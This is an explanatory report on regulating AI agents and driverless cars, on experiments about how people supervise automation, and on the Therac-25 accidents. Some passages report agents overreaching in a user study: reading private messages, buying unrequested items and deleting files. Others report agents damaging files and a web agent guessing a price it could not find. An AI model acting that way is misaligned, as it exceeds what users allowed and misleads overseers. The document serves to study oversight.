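Providers cannot test in advance every sequence of actions an agent could take. An agent that can use any of *k* tools at each of *n* steps has up to *k*ⁿ possible sequences. Over six steps, that is a million sequences with ten tools and 64 million with twenty. Many of these will be harmless, and a provider can remove whole groups of dangerous ones by withholding a tool. For example, an agent that summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

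Nannini and colleagues put great weight on such limits, which the provider enforces outside the model. They do not count a written instruction not to delete files as a security control, because the model may not follow it or an attacker may override it. They also want providers to keep dated records of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, so that providers can detect drift from the original assessment. In their view, a provider that cannot trace drift in a high-risk agent cannot lawfully sell it in the EU. They wrote before the Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, so their conclusion applies to hiring agents from December 2027.

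Tools made by other companies are harder to control. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system should have written agreements with its suppliers, but it has none with a booking service that its agent finds while running. Nannini et al. and Gardhouse et al. both observe that the companies behind such tools fall almost entirely outside the Act.

### Where the legal scholars disagree

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft helped to fund, covers a wider set of laws: the AI Act and UK rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services. Reed and colleagues agree with the other two teams that nobody in the supply chain has a full view of an agent's risks. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the customer knows how it will be used, but neither knows both.

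The three teams disagree about how well the AI Act can regulate agents. Nannini and colleagues think its requirements already cover agents in principle, and they treat compliance largely as an engineering task, parts of which remain unsolved. Gardhouse and colleagues think some of the requirements fit agents poorly. The accuracy requirement, for instance, assumes there is a correct answer, but there may be none when an agent divides scarce housing aid among families. Reed and colleagues believe the basic methods of regulation still work, but they criticise the Act for prescribing detailed processes that are too rigid for some uses and don't cover others at all.

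The Act's human oversight rules require a high-risk system to have a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an automatic shutdown needs someone to specify the trigger in advance, and that stopping an agent does not undo a payment it has already made. Nannini and colleagues propose holding an irreversible action until a person approves it, while the agent continues with work that does not depend on it. This looks workable for a single payment or email, since the approver does not have to understand the model's reasoning. It helps less with harm that builds up over many acceptable steps, such as when an agent gradually comes to favour one kind of applicant.

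Researchers disagree more sharply about who should do more. Reed and colleagues think regulation already puts too much responsibility on the organisation using the AI, which must answer for risks that arose further up the supply chain. They would extend the regulation of each industry to its suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act requires too little of deployers. A provider must design ways to oversee a high-risk system, but they find no clear duty on the deployer to put those measures into practice.

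Both complaints can be right because they concern different risks. The clinic decides whether its agent can send a message without approval, while the developer is better placed to know how often the model invents a qualification that an applicant does not have.

Reed and colleagues also propose that, until better measures exist, an AI system's decisions should be at least as good as a human's would be in the same situation. A nurse could then review the agent's replies to patients as if a colleague had written them. But matching a nurse's average performance would not make the risks equal, because one nurse's mistake affects that nurse's patients, while an agent's mistake may recur in every clinic that uses the same model.

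### Duties on the underlying model

Most agents run on a general-purpose model, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the AI Act regulates these models separately. Every provider of such a model must document it and tell the companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

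A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers had signed it and Meta had refused. The code requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test a model with tools attached, as it would work inside an agent, and report the results to the AI Office by the time they release the model.

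This is the closest thing to prior review that a general-purpose agent faces in the EU, but the provider chooses which tests and safeguards are appropriate and does not have to wait for approval. The four risks also concern large-scale harm, so a model can pass every test and still power an agent that rejects good applicants or gives a patient bad advice.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Where the same company makes the model and the agent, as with ChatGPT Agent, the AI Office supervises both.

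Staffing may limit how much the AI Office can do with these powers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 employees in late 2025, in six units, two of which deal with the rules relevant to agents. METR, which works almost entirely on evaluating the risks of advanced agents, had 30. The AI Office also paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while the UK's AI Security Institute paid $126,000 to $175,000. In the first use of the new regime, the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

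Under the Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link to its model or high-risk system. That link can be hard to establish for an agent, because the cause may lie in the model, a tool, the customer's settings or some combination of them, and different companies hold the evidence. The Act does not require the company that built an agent to report incidents if the agent is not high-risk, unless the company also provides a model with systemic risk.

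### Rules written for agents

Governments have begun to write documents specifically about agents, but few of them create new legal duties.

| Instrument | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026) | Limits on agents' access, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities | No |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative of the US standards agency NIST (February 2026) | Security, identity and technical standards for agents | No |
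| Guidance from Spain's data protection authority (February 2026) | How existing data protection law applies to agents | The guidance is not, but the law is |
| UN Model Law on Automated Contracting | Who is bound by a contract that an automated system makes | Only where a country adopts it |
| California's and New York's laws on frontier AI | Safety duties on large developers of advanced models | Yes, but neither is specific to agents |

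Singapore's framework recommends that companies decide, before deploying an agent, which tools and data it may use and which actions need a person's approval. It also warns that the people giving approval may come to trust the agent too much. Ignoring this advice is not itself illegal, though a court might treat the framework as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

The US work is at an earlier stage. NIST began by asking the public for evidence on threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. NIST standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

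The Spanish guidance has more legal force behind it, because the authority that wrote it can fine companies under data protection law. It adopts a rule of thumb from security researchers that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and actions that affect people. The clinic's agent combines all three when it answers patients, since anyone can write to the clinic, the records are confidential and the reply may change what a patient does. The rule is crude but easy to check, and it does not depend on how anyone describes the agent's purpose.

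Under the UN model law, if the clinic's agent books 40 hotel rooms instead of four, the clinic is generally bound by the booking. Reed and colleagues note an exception where the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend. These rules determine who pays for a mistake but don't make mistakes less likely.

California and New York attach duties to the developer, while the EU attaches them to the system's intended purpose. A large developer therefore cannot avoid these duties by describing its agent as a general assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues point out, as a drawback, that a small company can release a very capable agent and remain outside both laws.

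### The Cybercab's certification

Physical machines raise the same problem of fit, but detailed rules for them already exist. Tesla's Cybercab is a driverless taxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable federal safety standards.

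NHTSA opened audit AQ26002 the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

Much depends on the meaning of "applicable". The federal standards were written for cars with drivers. The brake standard, for example, was written to require a foot control, and the mirror standard describes what a driver must be able to see. Tesla could argue that a rule about the driver's view has no purpose in a car without a driver. NHTSA could reply that the rule covers every passenger car, and that a maker unable to meet it needs an exemption.

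NHTSA faced a similar question in November 2015, when Google asked about a car without manual controls. In its reply the following February, the agency agreed to treat the driving software as the "driver" under some standards, but it would not use interpretation to set aside an explicit requirement such as the foot-operated brake. In 2022 it amended several crash-protection standards to cover vehicles without a steering wheel.

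The cars can stay on the road during an audit. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab violates a standard, Tesla will have to recall it and the agency can seek fines, but passengers will already have begun using the car.

The federal standards cover equipment, such as brakes and lights, and protection in a crash, but not whether the software will detect a truck stopped across the lane. A Cybercab could meet every standard without anyone outside Tesla having examined how well it drives.

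### Exemptions and staged permits

A carmaker that cannot meet a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, but it must give evidence, usually that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The agency publishes the petition for comment and can attach conditions. The main exemptions last up to two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months.

NHTSA granted the first exemption for a driverless vehicle in 2020, to Nuro's small delivery robot, and required the company to report on how the robot performed. General Motors petitioned in 2022 for an exemption for the Cruise Origin, a van without a steering wheel, but abandoned the vehicle in 2024 while still waiting for a decision.

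Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, first certified that its vehicle, which has no manual controls, met federal safety standards. NHTSA investigated the certification. In August 2025 the agency closed that investigation and gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles on public roads. Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met the standards.

Self-certification avoids the delay that General Motors faced, but it also avoids the public evidence, conditions and limit on vehicle numbers that come with an exemption. NHTSA's estimate of 1,000 Cybercabs would fit within that limit, but the limit would matter more if Tesla expands the service as planned.

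Federal law covers how a vehicle is built, while the states decide who may operate it on their roads. California issues permits in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has separate permits for:

1. testing with a safety driver in the car;
2. testing without a driver; and
3. deployment to the public.

A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. To test without a driver, a company must show the DMV that it has at least $5 million in insurance or other funds, a communication link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police and fire services, and it must report collisions. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk, as it did with Cruise in 2023.

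The DMV relies heavily on the company's own testing and statements when it issues permits, so the permits do not amount to a driving test. They are useful mainly because they limit how many people are exposed while evidence builds up, and give a regulator a simple way to stop the service. Texas, where the Cybercab operates, requires less. A 2025 law requires driverless commercial services to obtain state authorisation, but the state grants it largely on the company's own declarations.

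### Whether a new form escapes regulation

The claim that a product in a new form escapes regulation is strongest for software. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated illegal images made with Grok, an AI model that people could use inside the social network X or as a separate service. According to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom could examine whether X had protected its users from seeing such images, but it had no power to investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them.

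With cars, by contrast, a driverless vehicle can face more rules than one with driver assistance. In California, a company needs no driverless permit to sell a car with Level 2 driver assistance, because the law treats the person at the wheel as the driver. If the company removes the driver, it needs several permits and must report collisions, even if the software is identical.

The United Kingdom has gone further with a law specifically for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for the vehicles and the companies that operate them, including what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for the car. Driver assistance has no equivalent test. Automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

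The rules differ partly because a state controls its roads and can require a permit before a car uses them. An agent reaches its users through a website or a download, and most of the services it acts on belong to other companies. A regulator that wanted to test agents before allowing their use would also have to decide what to test, since the same agent may book flights and read patients' messages.

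## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Autonomy added to a regulated product usually relies on a person to notice and correct its failures, but few product laws require anyone to test whether people can do this. Researchers have tested this for decades, first in control rooms and cockpits, and more recently with drivers and users of software agents.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied industrial plants and drew some examples from flight decks. Designers often saw human operators as unreliable and automated as much of their work as they could. Operators kept the work that designers could not automate, and they now also had to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes people worse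 at both new tasks.

An operator who regularly controls the temperature of a chemical reactor by hand can bring it to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. After two years of watching a computer do this, the same operator is likely to overshoot and overcorrect, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from the last adjustment. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people best remember what they use often.

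The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal from an operator whose skills have declined.

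The first people to supervise a new system can rely on skills from years of manual work, but their successors may never acquire those skills. Even experienced staff can lose skill, as seems to have happened to some endoscopists who worked with AI.

Bainbridge cited experiments from the 1940s and 1950s in which even highly motivated people's attention slipped after about half an hour of watching a display where little happened. An alarm can alert people to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

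When a computer works faster than its supervisor or considers more information, the supervisor also cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to check it.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment. Parts of its argument apply to some products better than others. A driver who uses driver assistance only on motorways still practises driving in town, and a worker checking an agent's draft contract can spend hours on it. Loss of attention is a more general problem than loss of skill, because it can affect someone who drove the same car manually that morning.

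### When people stop checking

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied this loss of attention in a 1993 laboratory experiment. Volunteers used a simplified flight simulator, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to step in whenever the system missed a fault. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between higher and lower reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, people caught nearly all the failures.

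Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. The habit is hard to break partly because it is often sensible to shift attention to the task that seems to need it.

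Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose a rival explanation, that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If competing tasks cause the problem, a driver should put the phone away. If having too little to do causes it, a driver with no phone may still be slow to react, and the car should leave the driver more of the work.

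### The trade-off between routine work and recovery

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, from areas such as air traffic control and process control, to find out what happens as automation does more of a task. They counted automation as greater if the computer did more stages of the work (gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or more within a stage. They calculated how closely each measure followed the degree of automation, on a scale from +1 (the measure rises with every step up in automation) to −1 (it falls with every step).

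| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person has to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but worsened recovery from failure. The recovery result is less certain because only five of the nine experiments found a decline. The analysis used rank orders, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how many more errors people made.

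The trade-off was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only interprets information with automation that also chooses an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, although the recovery figure appears to rest on only two of the six. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation. Driver assistance and software agents both choose actions, so they are the type of automation with worse recovery.

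### Taking back control of a car

A driver may have only seconds to recover from a failure. Researchers usually study this by putting people in a simulated self-driving car, giving them another task, and then asking them to take over. Takeover time is the time from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device and when they had already experienced a takeover during the experiment. They also took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone or no signal.

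*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, with individual means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a 2016 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues with 72 drivers, younger drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, with standard deviations of about one second. In another experiment, older drivers who were reading when the request to take over came took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

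At 70 mph, a car travels 31.3 metres for every second of takeover time, the time before the driver acts.

| Takeover time | Distance travelled at 70 mph |
|---|---|
| 1.14 s: average in carmakers' reports from real roads | 36 m |
| 2.72 s: average across the 129 studies | 85 m |
| 4.33 s: average for older drivers who were reading | 135 m |
| 8.01 s: a slow driver in that group, two standard deviations above average | 251 m |
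| 19.79 s: slowest average in any study | 619 m |

After the driver takes over, the car still needs 75 metres to brake to a stop from 70 mph, according to the UK Highway Code. A driver with the average takeover time would therefore need about 160 metres in total, and the slow driver in the reading group would need more than 320 metres.

The slow responses matter more for safety than the average. Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that the combined figures were averages and that individual drivers could have been much slower. They added that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second but swerves into the next lane would still record a short takeover time.

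The real-road figure of 1.14 seconds comes from vehicles that companies were testing, where the person at the wheel was typically a trained employee paid to watch. An owner driving home from work may be much less alert.

Most of these experiments also concern Level 3 systems, which warn the driver to take over. A Level 2 system may give no warning because it has not detected the stopped truck. The driver then has to notice both the truck and the car's failure to brake, and the car is getting closer to the truck before any takeover time begins. However, a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on whether such drivers do so as mixed.

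### Whether attention reminders work

Carmakers try to keep drivers watching the road during Level 2 automation by giving them reminders. The car gives a reminder when it detects that the driver's hands are off the wheel or, if it has a camera like the one in Ford's BlueCruise, that the driver's eyes are off the road.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested reminders on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes behind another vehicle. That vehicle then pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not react. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it, apparently expecting the car to deal with it. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent these crashes.

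A driver-monitoring camera is useful for detecting when someone is reading a phone, but it cannot determine whether a driver who is looking ahead has understood that the car will not brake.

### Catching an agent's mistakes

People who supervise software agents usually have more time than drivers, but they still miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, which also displayed a comment identifying the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the check but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case.

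The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Of those who missed a defect and rated their confidence, 79% rated it four or five out of five. Skilled programmers had a success rate of 57%, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People who found the defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Smart glasses recorded participants' eye movements, but these did not reliably show who would find the defect. As in the test-track experiment, people could look at the problem without recognising it.

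A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a rough estimate. If larger experiments confirmed it, that would suggest occasional reminders don't keep people careful for long.

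### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they act. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of asking for permission on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, shopping and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed to carry out its instructions and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

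| How the assistant got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved or refused every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 10.9 | About 40% |

Requiring people to approve every action gave the best protection, but they still let through about two in five of the unrequested actions. When a model removed eight harmless actions from the queue, people were no more careful with the rest. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to every user in that group, so the users approved the ones that went ahead.

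Rules set in advance did worst, mainly because people hesitated to decide ahead of time. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a user is protected.

Some of these approvals were probably reasonable. Of the 34 people who approved every action themselves, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers might welcome it. The 12 who let the assistant delete the timesheet are harder to excuse.

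Outside the laboratory, people can stop reading prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, found that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Logs from deployed agents also show that experienced users let more actions run without approving each one.

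### Plans and summaries

An agent can show its user a plan beforehand or a summary afterwards. Both save time, but an agent can still carry out a sensible plan incorrectly. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with 248 people on everyday tasks such as booking flights, found that agents worked well when the plan was good and the user stayed involved while the agent carried it out. Plans that only looked plausible led people to trust agents when they should not have.

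In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies to find a better display. Each had 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The answer was wrong in ten of 12 completed attempts. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it, and only three of the participants noticed.

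The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of this gap may come from differences in task difficulty. But several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart made that process especially prominent.

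For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. With it, participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds with the old display. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. However, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one.

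Supervision looks better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested people on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Twenty-two people did some tasks themselves and in others watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent, which they could stop. On a page with a harmful option already selected, 33% avoided the trap when working alone and 80% when overseeing the agent. People also did better when overseeing the agent on most of the other designs that had fooled them. This may be partly because Operator paused for confirmation at several of the traps, including the preselected option, which drew people's attention to them. But people watching the agent also tended to follow its path and pay less attention to the rest of the page. When a website wrongly implied that visitors had to register, people overseeing the agent did worse than people working alone (25% against 40%).

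### What laboratory work cannot show

These experiments were short. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, and the drivers on the test track supervised the car for half an hour. People who use the same system every day for a year have far more time to fall out of the habit of checking it.

Failures were also far more common in these experiments than in a good product. Two thirds of the coding tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* began with faulty code, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment went beyond the instructions. People who meet several errors in an hour have reason to stay alert, so in this respect the experiments probably overstate how well people supervise automation.

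Participants usually know that someone is observing them, and may try harder as a result. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study with warnings of four, eight or 12 seconds, the experimenter told drivers when to start a distracting task and the screen counted down to the end of automated driving. Drivers on a real motorway have no experimenter with them. But volunteers have less to lose than someone whose own money or life is at risk, so artificial conditions could bias the results either way.

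Many volunteers also had little experience of the work. In 14 of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in real plants, where many systems interact. The experiments do show that capable people can fail as supervisors in simple conditions, but they cannot establish how often a particular driver or clinician will fail. That requires accident reports and records of use.

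### Whether better design can restore attention

One reply to this evidence is that it condemns bad designs and leaves supervision itself intact. Bainbridge was not fatalistic either, and suggested remedies that still apply:

- Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator.
- Automation should fail obviously. A system that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover.
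- If the operator has to check the computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.
- If a failure would develop within seconds, the response must be automatic. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Some experiments support keeping people active. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they decided whether to fire at a target the computer had found and identified than when the computer did everything. This fits Onnasch and colleagues' advice to keep people involved in choosing actions if recovery matters.

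Feedback may also help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw after three tasks how their work had actually performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

Liang and colleagues propose a car that estimates how long its driver will need to take over and adds a safety margin, so a driver reading a book would get an earlier warning than one looking at the road. They caution against warning everyone very early, because drivers may treat an early warning as a false alarm and ignore it. The idea is promising, but it works only if the car detects its own limits in time, and an adjustable warning can't help with an obstacle the system never recognises.

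Design can improve supervision, and it works best when it gives the person a real part in the task. But a larger role for the person reduces the convenience that led people to buy the automation. An agent that requires its user to choose every action may be safer, but many users will turn that feature off.

### Removing the supervisor

The other way to end complacency is to stop relying on a human supervisor. A driverless taxi's safety does not depend on its passenger watching the road. But even a poor supervisor catches some errors, and those errors go uncaught without one.

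If a system makes a harmful error in a fraction *f* of its tasks and a supervisor catches a share *c* of those errors, the fraction of tasks that end in harm is *f* × (1 − *c*). If the system errs once in 100 tasks and the supervisor catches 39% of the errors, as the programmers did with silent defects, about 61 tasks in 10,000 end in harm, compared with 100 without the supervisor. A developer who removed the supervisor would have to cut the system's error rate by 39% to keep the public as safe as before.

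This calculation favours removing the supervisor where people catch very little, such as failures that leave a driver one second to act, and keeping one where there is time to check and a mistake is hard to reverse, as with a large payment. But it treats all errors alike, although people and software tend to miss different ones. A driver who would be too slow to avoid a stopped truck may easily recognise that the car is heading for a flooded road, a danger its developers may never have tested for.

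People who supervise automation can also notice and report its failures. If a car fails to brake and the driver has to step in, the driver knows about the failure and can complain to the regulator even if nobody was hurt. When an unsupervised agent sends a customer the wrong price, its owner may not find out until the customer complains.

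## Accident reports on the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Between 1985 and 1987, a cancer-treatment machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. Both products were new versions of machines with long service records, and in both the manufacturer had given software control of a function that could kill people if it went wrong. Regulators allowed both into use after reviews that relied heavily on what they knew about the older models.

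### The Therac-25 and its predecessors

A medical accelerator treats shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the machine places a metal target in the beam to turn the electrons into X-rays, then a cone-shaped filter to even out the X-rays. The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment does. If that stronger beam reaches a patient without the target and filter in place, the patient receives an enormous dose.

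Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French firm CGR built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding a computer to older accelerators. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the computer only made those machines more convenient. They could work without the computer, and they kept the circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if something was out of place.

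AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and began selling it in late 1982. Its engineers adapted software from the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20, but they left out many of the earlier machines' hardware interlocks and relied on the software instead. One programmer wrote the code over several years and apparently left little documentation. The borrowed routines had a good record, but nobody had checked how much of that record was due to the interlocks.

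In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without explaining the figure.

The FDA cleared the Therac-25 through premarket notification, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In July 1986, after two overdoses at one Texas clinic, the FDA asked for a documented software test plan. AECL, the manufacturer, replied that no single plan existed because it had tested the hardware and software together over many years.

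### How an overdose happened

The best-understood accidents took place at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. On 21 March 1986, a patient came in for his ninth treatment, and this is what happened:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, the more common treatment, although the prescription was for electrons.
2. The machine began setting its magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to an "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within those eight seconds.
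4. Because of a programming error, the software stopped looking for edits early in the eight seconds. It kept the X-ray beam settings, while another part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable that held the target and filter to the electron position.
5. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.
6. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It reported a dose far below the prescription, because the beam had overwhelmed its detectors.
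7. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as was normal after a pause, and the machine fired again.

The prescription was for 180 rads. Simulations later suggested that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the operator fired the beam again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

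Only an experienced operator could correct the entry fast enough to trigger the fault, so the risk grew as staff became more skilled.

The operator was supposed to supervise the machine but had little information to do it with. The manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified to having learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. This looks like the complacency psychologists have produced in the laboratory. More care might not have helped, though, because the display showed too small a dose.

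### Six accidents in 20 months

| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Explanation at first | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | AECL said the suspected fault was impossible | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
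| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower | "Cause unknown" | Scarring and minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An electric shock | Paralysis; died five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | The editing fault | Died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | A different software fault | Died in April |

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault, but it blamed a switch and modified the design. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima later developed burns, the hospital's physicist gave that figure as a reason for not suspecting the machine. Staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the marks.

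In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. It told the Tyler hospital the same in March, according to that hospital's physicist, although AECL's own staff had investigated the Hamilton accident and the Marietta patient had sued four months earlier. Nobody outside the company could easily have checked, because US law required manufacturers to report serious injuries but did not require hospitals to do so until 1990. Congress's auditors found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

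Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, found the cause after the second overdose there. He worked with the operator, who remembered every keystroke, until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them to type faster.

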